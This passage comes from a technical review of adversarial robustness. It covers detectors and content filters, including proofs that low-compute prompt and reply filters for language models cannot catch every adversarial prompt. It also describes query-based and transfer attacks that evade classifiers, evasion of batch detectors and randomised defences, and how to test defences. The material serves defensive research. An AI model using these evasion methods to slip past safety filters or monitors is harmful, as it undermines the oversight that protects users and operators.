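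The task was constructed for the proof, and the practical evidence is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite one study in which none of the defences that do extra computation on each input did better than fixed defences under adaptive attack. They also cite experiments in which language models that reason before answering became more robust when given more time to reason, with some exceptions.

For classification, they prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, there is an attack that beats every weaker defender, a defence that beats every weaker attacker, or both. Their defence flags an input when two classifiers label it differently, because at least one of them must be wrong. They do not know whether the result extends to generative tasks, where two different outputs may both be good answers and disagreement therefore does not prove an error.

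### Where refusing does help

Tramèr's proof depends on a symmetric distance. Suppose an attacker can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. To recover the original from the altered file, the search has to remove keywords, and it may end at a file missing some of the original's keywords. The detector's guarantee covers only files with keywords added, so this file's label could be wrong. The proof also fails for printed patches, such as those in AdROD's tests, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality.

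If attackers can submit any input, a classifier that always answers cannot guarantee a low error rate, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit that input repeatedly. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier that may refuse to answer can offer such a guarantee. The classifier first trains on labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about it then chooses a batch of inputs, and the classifier examines the whole batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to reject.

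To see how refusing helps, suppose a file is harmful exactly when some measurement of it falls within an unknown interval. In the training data, files at 4, 5 and 6 are harmful and files at 2 and 9 are harmless. Anything from 4 to 6 must be harmful, and anything up to 2 or from 9 upwards must be harmless. A classifier that refuses to classify files in the gaps between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 9 makes no errors, whatever the attacker sends. As the training set grows, the gaps shrink and fewer legitimate files fall into them.

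If the training data contain no harmful files, the harmful interval could lie in any gap between the harmless ones. The batch helps because the classifier can reject any gap that contains suspiciously many of the new files.

The guarantee bounds both the errors on the batch and the share of legitimate inputs rejected. It allows the classifier to reject all of the attacker's inputs, which is what a filter's operator wants. However, the correct rule must belong to a known family of limited flexibility, such as intervals, and the classifier must wait for a batch of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tested the method only in simple experiments on handwritten letters.

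*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have mostly used Tramèr's reduction to cast doubt on detectors, which leaves the benefits of rejection unclear. The paper returns to small perturbations and applies his construction to a classifier that sees its test inputs in advance. In theory, this can greatly reduce the training data needed for robustness.

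### Filters with less computing power than the model

Computing time, which Tramèr's proof ignores, is the basis of a limit on filters for language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider an operator who screens each prompt before the model receives it. They make five assumptions:

- Nobody has established that the model is safe, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
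- Innocent prompts are varied, and a program much weaker than the model can generate them.
- The filter's makers can train it on data and on the model's replies, but in use it runs much faster than the model and has no full access to the model's internals.
- The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts.
- Some computing problems take a minimum time to solve, however many processors work on them at once. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof.

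Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs that much faster than the model can tell these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The adversarial prompts take about as little computing time to generate as the innocent ones.

A filter that cannot tell two kinds of prompt apart flags both at nearly the same rate. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it catches about 1% of the attacks, and moving the threshold changes both figures together. Running more fast filters side by side doesn't help either, because together they still count as one fast filter. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, notes from a course at MIT, that the time limit applies to the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

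This argument holds even if the adversarial prompt resembles no particular original, and it doesn't rely on distances or volumes in high-dimensional space. A defender therefore can't escape the limit by showing that real prompts are localised or that the attacker can edit in only a few directions. NIST describes a separate proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt.

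The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic, since operators use filters partly because they take little compute. Ball and colleagues argue that if a filter were as capable as the model, the operator could use it in place of the model, but would also have to ask whether the filter itself was safe. The theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. An operator willing to run one might do better, although Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that attackers might also fool that filter.

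### Models built for the proof

One objection is that the vulnerable model exists only because the proof constructs it. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". Marinov and Fitzgerald, whose lecturer was Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, say more explicitly that for any honest model, the proof builds a malicious replacement that behaves normally on innocent prompts. It does not show that a given deployed model, trained honestly, is open to such an attack.

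The theorem rules out a general guarantee, so nobody can prove that a low-compute filter makes every possible model safe without using some knowledge of the model's internals. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem supports when it suggests that the results should hold for any filter-based system, now or in future. A particular model may have properties that make a low-compute filter sufficient, but the operator would need some way to show that it has them.

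Ball and colleagues regard the result as a practical warning against overconfidence in prompt filters, particularly when attackers design prompts with care, as long as nobody can reliably interpret the internals of language models. They point out that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, a thief stole more than 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. That example is a reason to pay attention to such results, but it doesn't show how likely this one is to matter. Quanta Magazine reports a later test in which attacks inspired by the theorem, but without any real cryptography, got past filters on several deployed models.

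An operator can also screen the model's replies. Ball and colleagues prove a limit here too, even for filters that run for longer than the model. For any model, they construct both a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful replies from the first model's ordinary ones.

The result matters most when harm is hard to recognise from the reply alone. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client to cut costs. They acknowledge that a filter on replies is trivial to build if harmful replies are easy to recognise. Such a filter could stop harmful replies even if no fast filter could recognise the prompts that led to them.

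## What a defender can change

A defender can alter most parts of the attack problem. Hiding the detectors doesn't change the feasible set but makes it harder to search. Retraining the detectors moves the boundary of the accepted set. Limiting what an input may contain leaves the attacker fewer directions to move in. Limiting repeated attempts reduces what an attacker can gain from an evasive input.

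### Information: secrecy, queries and randomness

An attacker who cannot see a detector can attack a surrogate and hope that the result carries over. The linear approximation gives a rough estimate of how much this secrecy helps the defender. If the gradients of the surrogate and the real detector have a cosine of c, a step along the surrogate's gradient lowers the real score only c times as fast as the best step would, so the attacker needs a change 1/c times as large. A cosine of 0.5 doubles the size of the change needed, but a cosine of 0.9 adds only 11%.

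The shape of the surrogate's loss also affects whether an attack transfers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* found that simpler surrogates usually work better, even against complicated targets. A complex model tends to have a bumpy loss whose shape depends on the training data, so the attacker's search can settle in a dip that the target's loss does not have. The study covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, and the attackers could not query the target. It also found that targets with smaller input gradients were harder to attack. A defender can reduce these gradients by penalising large weights during training.

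Secrecy protects less if the attacker can submit inputs and see the verdicts. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) studied detectors that divide the input space into two regions, at least one of them convex. This family includes every linear detector and every ensemble of linear detectors. The attacker sees only whether each input passes, and wants one that passes with at most slightly more change than the minimum needed, measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each coordinate.

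The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the input dimension d. This is easiest to see when the flagged region is the convex one. The inputs that cost at most C form a solid with 2d corners, each of which changes a single coordinate. If the detector flags every corner, it also flags everything between them, because the region is convex, so no change costing C or less can succeed. If any corner passes, the attacker has a solution that costs C. Testing the corners therefore shows whether the lowest cost is above C, and a binary search over C narrows the range.

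If the attacker knows that the lowest cost is between 1 and 1,024, seven rounds are enough to get within 10% of it. A PDF described by 100 keyword counts has 200 corners, so the search takes at most 1,400 queries. A small colour image takes at most about 43,000. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the detector's boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex region.

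Nelson and colleagues assume that the detector is fixed and deterministic, that the attacker knows which features it uses, and that the attacker can query any combination of feature values without limit. A defender can try to break each of these assumptions. The search is also easy to notice, because every query is a variation on the attack the attacker wants to deliver. The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their regions are not convex, but they are still vulnerable to queries, as Gilmer and colleagues showed using random lines.

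Randomising the detector makes each verdict less informative to an attacker, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying images. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks frequently break such defences and that testing them properly requires more resources. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as Zhang and colleagues did against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble. AdROD's changing networks did better, but only its makers have reported adaptive attacks on it.

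Randomising a detector also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same input. If the detector misses a particular input 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. A deterministic detector would give the same verdict every time.

### Decision regions: training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the boundaries themselves. At each step, the defender attacks the current model and then adjusts it to do better on the altered inputs. If J is the model's loss on the correct label and θ stands for its parameters, the defender solves

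$$
\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).
$$

The inner maximum is an evasion attack with a fixed budget. The defender approximates this maximum by projected gradient descent. Huang and colleagues, for example, took ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

A defender can train a classifier and a detector together by treating "flagged" as an extra label. The inner problem then becomes

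$$
\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; \min\{\,J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i),\; J_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\, \text{flagged})\,\}.
$$

The defender uses the smaller of the two losses because either answer stops the attack. The defender also needs to include the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs, because otherwise the system could achieve a low loss by flagging every input.

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers without a detector. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. That model dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a network of a different design.

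*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%. This defence classifies each image partly based on the other images in its batch, which obstructs gradient attacks, so the paper uses its own attack procedure. About 75% is the safer figure until someone else has attacked the defence.

Much of the recent progress has come from training on extra images made by generative models. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, one network reached 63.96% with a million generated images, and 67.31% with twenty million images and three times as many training passes.

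More data may not bring the figure close to 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts a ceiling of about 90% at this budget. In a small test, people looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the paper's best network had misclassified. Assuming they would label all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. Some attacks at a budget of 8/255 therefore seem to mislead people too, and it is unclear whether a classifier should keep the original label for those images.

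Adversarial training makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On average, all 98 models were 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. In a filter, some of these extra errors would be false alarms.

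The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Huang and colleagues trained their best model at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and its robust accuracy is 72.03% at that budget and 91.74% at 2/255. At an L2 budget of 0.5 it scores 73.68%, below the 86.06% that Wu and colleagues report for a vision transformer at the same budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that even shifting or rotating an image can fool state-of-the-art models.

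Tramèr's conversion turns a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 into a detector with the same robust accuracy at 16/255, at least in theory. That detector would reject or mislabel about a quarter of ordinary images.

### Judging inputs in batches

A defender can also add a constraint that applies to many inputs at once. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the network's internal representations of the images spread out and how they respond to a little random noise. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the two sets together to see how much they differ by chance, keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

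On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, the detector caught every batch of ten images altered by a standard attack. Zhou and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack designed to fool the classifier and reduce the measured differences at the same time. The detector still caught 81.8% of batches of ten, 99.8% of batches of twenty and all batches of thirty. The spread measurement alone caught only 18.6% of batches of ten, down from 100% under the standard attack. It was harder to disguise the response to noise while still fooling the classifier.

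An attacker can evade this detector by mixing a few altered images with many clean ones. When 80% of the images in each batch of 50 were clean, the detector caught only 35% of batches, even though the attack was not adaptive. A change in what legitimate users send can also trigger the detector.

The adaptive result isn't settled either. Earlier batch detectors also looked reliable until Kaya and colleagues designed an attack for them. The adaptive attack on USAD was run by the detector's makers, and it combines both aims in one objective, which can waste perturbation. An outside group might well find a stronger attack.

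### Guarantees from random noise

A better attack can lower any measured robust accuracy, but it can't overturn a certificate, because a certificate covers every attack within a stated distance. The most widely applicable certification method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

For a detector, it works as follows. The operator makes many copies of the input and adds separate bell-curve noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. The detector examines all the copies, and the system flags the input if the detector flags more than half of them. If the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies of the original input, the system will also flag every altered version within a Euclidean distance of

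$$
R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).
$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the input, and changing the input moves the whole cloud. Among detectors that flag 99% of the original cloud, the easiest to evade has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with 1% of the cloud beyond it. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16, so the cloud has to move that far before half of it has crossed. For any other detector that flags 99% of the original cloud, it has to move at least as far before half of it goes unflagged.

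The proof uses only the detector's verdicts, so it also applies to an ensemble. However, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is very strong on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The detector has to recognise attacks despite this noise, without raising too many false alarms on legitimate images.

The operator also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If the detector flags every one of 1,000 copies, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a distance of 1.23. Doubling that distance would take about 17 million copies, even if the detector flagged them all.

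A Euclidean certificate also gives weak protection against small changes to every value. Changing each of d values by e moves the input by e√d, so a certificate of radius 1.16 covers changes of at most 1.16/√d per value. That limit is about 5.3 brightness levels out of 255 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, but only 0.8 levels for a 224 by 224 one.

Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied a broad class of methods that add independent noise from the same distribution to every value. They proved that, for a given noise level, the largest change per value that such a method can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

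A larger image may tolerate more noise, though. If someone doubles an image's width and height by copying pixels, a detector can average each block of four and halve the noise. The operator can then double σ, and the certified change per value stays the same. If the added pixels carry real detail instead, how far σ can increase depends on how much of that detail the detector needs.

Certificates can also cover a classifier that is allowed to reject inputs. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with an extra rejection label. They computed bounds through the network's layers to prove that every image within an L∞ budget would be either classified correctly or rejected. Such proofs still cover far fewer images than adversarially trained models appear to protect in tests. In Tramèr's comparison,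 the certified detector's guaranteed robust accuracy was only about half the best measured for a classifier at the same budget. Huang and colleagues add that certified defences often need much more computation for each input.

### Editable inputs: costly features and narrow formats

A defender can base the score on features that are hard for an attacker to change. Nelson and colleagues give each feature its own penalty for being changed, so removing the link that a spam message has to carry can incur a larger penalty than removing an ordinary word. The penalty is infinite for a feature that the attacker cannot give up.

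Suppose a spammer has to lower a linear spam filter's score by 6 points. One unit of effort lowers the score by 3 points when spent on rewording the message, by 0.25 when spent on moving to a more reputable server, and by 0.2 when spent on replacing the link. The easiest attack changes only the wording and takes 2 units. Making the server or the link harder to change would not affect this attack. If the filter ignored the wording, the easiest attack would take 24 units. If it capped the effect of rewording at 3 points, the easiest attack would take 13.

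Ignoring the features that attackers can easily change often discards useful information. A filter that ignores wording will miss spam that can be identified only by its wording. Features that are hard to change may also be scarce, as they were in the Flash malware that Maiorca and colleagues studied.

Alternatively, the operator can restrict the input format. A service that needs a date of birth can replace a text box with menus for the day, month and year. With 120 years to choose from, the menus allow 44,640 possible inputs, so the operator could test every one before launch. Pictures can't be restricted as completely, but a service can shrink every upload to a fixed size and save it again in a standard format, which removes some of the directions in which an attacker can change the image. The JPEG tests on AI-generated images showed that this helps some detectors more than others.

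A narrow format excludes legitimate inputs that do not fit it. If a specification excludes 3% of ten million legitimate messages a day, senders lose 300,000 messages a day, six times as many as they would lose to a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Some services cannot accept these losses, because people use them to submit varied text or pictures. Even a small accepted set can lie close to the inputs an attacker starts from.

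### Consequences: repeated attempts, delay and review

How often attackers succeed, and how much harm they do, depends on more than whether an evasive input exists. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker who can make 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator closes the account after three failures, that chance falls to about 3%, even though the feasible set is unchanged.

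Such a limit also makes searching by query harder. If the detector flags half of the 1,400 queries in the PDF example, and each account can be used until its third flag, the attacker needs about 233 accounts. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and on whether the operator can tell that one person controls them.

Delaying the verdict helps less against an attacker with many accounts. At one query an hour, 1,400 queries would take 58 days, and the operator could retrain the detector in that time. With many accounts, the attacker can send all the queries in a round together, and so has to wait for only seven rounds of verdicts. Delaying the action itself is more useful. A bank that holds a suspicious payment overnight can still cancel it if new evidence arrives, even if the payment passed every detector.

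Human reviewers add a constraint that the attacker cannot easily compute. A faint perturbation may hide a banned picture from a network, but a person still sees it. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending flagged batches to people for inspection, but the workload is a problem. A service that receives a million legitimate images a day, in batches of 50, would have 20,000 batches to test. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, reviewers would have to look at 1,000 batches, or 50,000 images, even on a day with no attacks.

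These measures do little against an attacker who prepares an input on an accurate surrogate model and needs to succeed only once. They work best when the attacker has to experiment on the real system or, like a spammer, succeed many times, and when the operator can undo the harm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that some researchers expect it will be enough in practice to lower the probability of harm with layered defences.

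### Testing a defence

AutoAttack is a common starting point for testing image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of four attacks with fixed settings and an automatic check of whether the searches have converged. Three of the attacks follow gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model. Fixed settings make scores comparable, but they do not adapt to an unusual defence such as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble, which did far worse under attacks designed for it than under AutoAttack.

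Testers also need to know how good their attacks are. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks, limiting each to the same total number of model evaluations and gradient calculations. Without such a limit, an attack may look better only because it restarted more often. Their software keeps the best perturbation found during the search, whereas many libraries return the last one. Even the best result from all the attacks is only an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that works, so a defence that survives all 102 may still fail against another.

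Anyone testing a detector should also attack the whole system jointly and state the false-alarm rate. If the defence depends on secrecy, query limits or a restricted format, the tester should state exactly what the attacker knows, how many queries they may make and which parts of the input they can edit. Repeating the test with each restriction removed would show how much of the protection depends on that restriction.

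These terms are harder to state when the target is a language model. Rando and colleagues point out that an image attack has a clear limit and measure of success, while an attacker may send a language model any text, and people can disagree about whether the reply is harmful. Automatic search is also less reliable on text, and human attackers still outperformed it when the paper was written. A defence can therefore look strong because it was tested with a weak automatic attack.

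Researchers often use another language model to judge whether replies are harmful. If the judge misses a harmful reply, a successful attack can look like a failure. This method may also favour a particular defence, because one that blocks every reply the judge would label harmful gets a perfect score, even if it lets through harmful replies that the judge misses.

Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration of serious harm can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For scientific work, they prefer formal problems with fixed rules, such as robustness to small changes in images. That problem remains largely unsolved after more than a decade of research, but the rules let researchers check one another's results and discover when a defence has failed.
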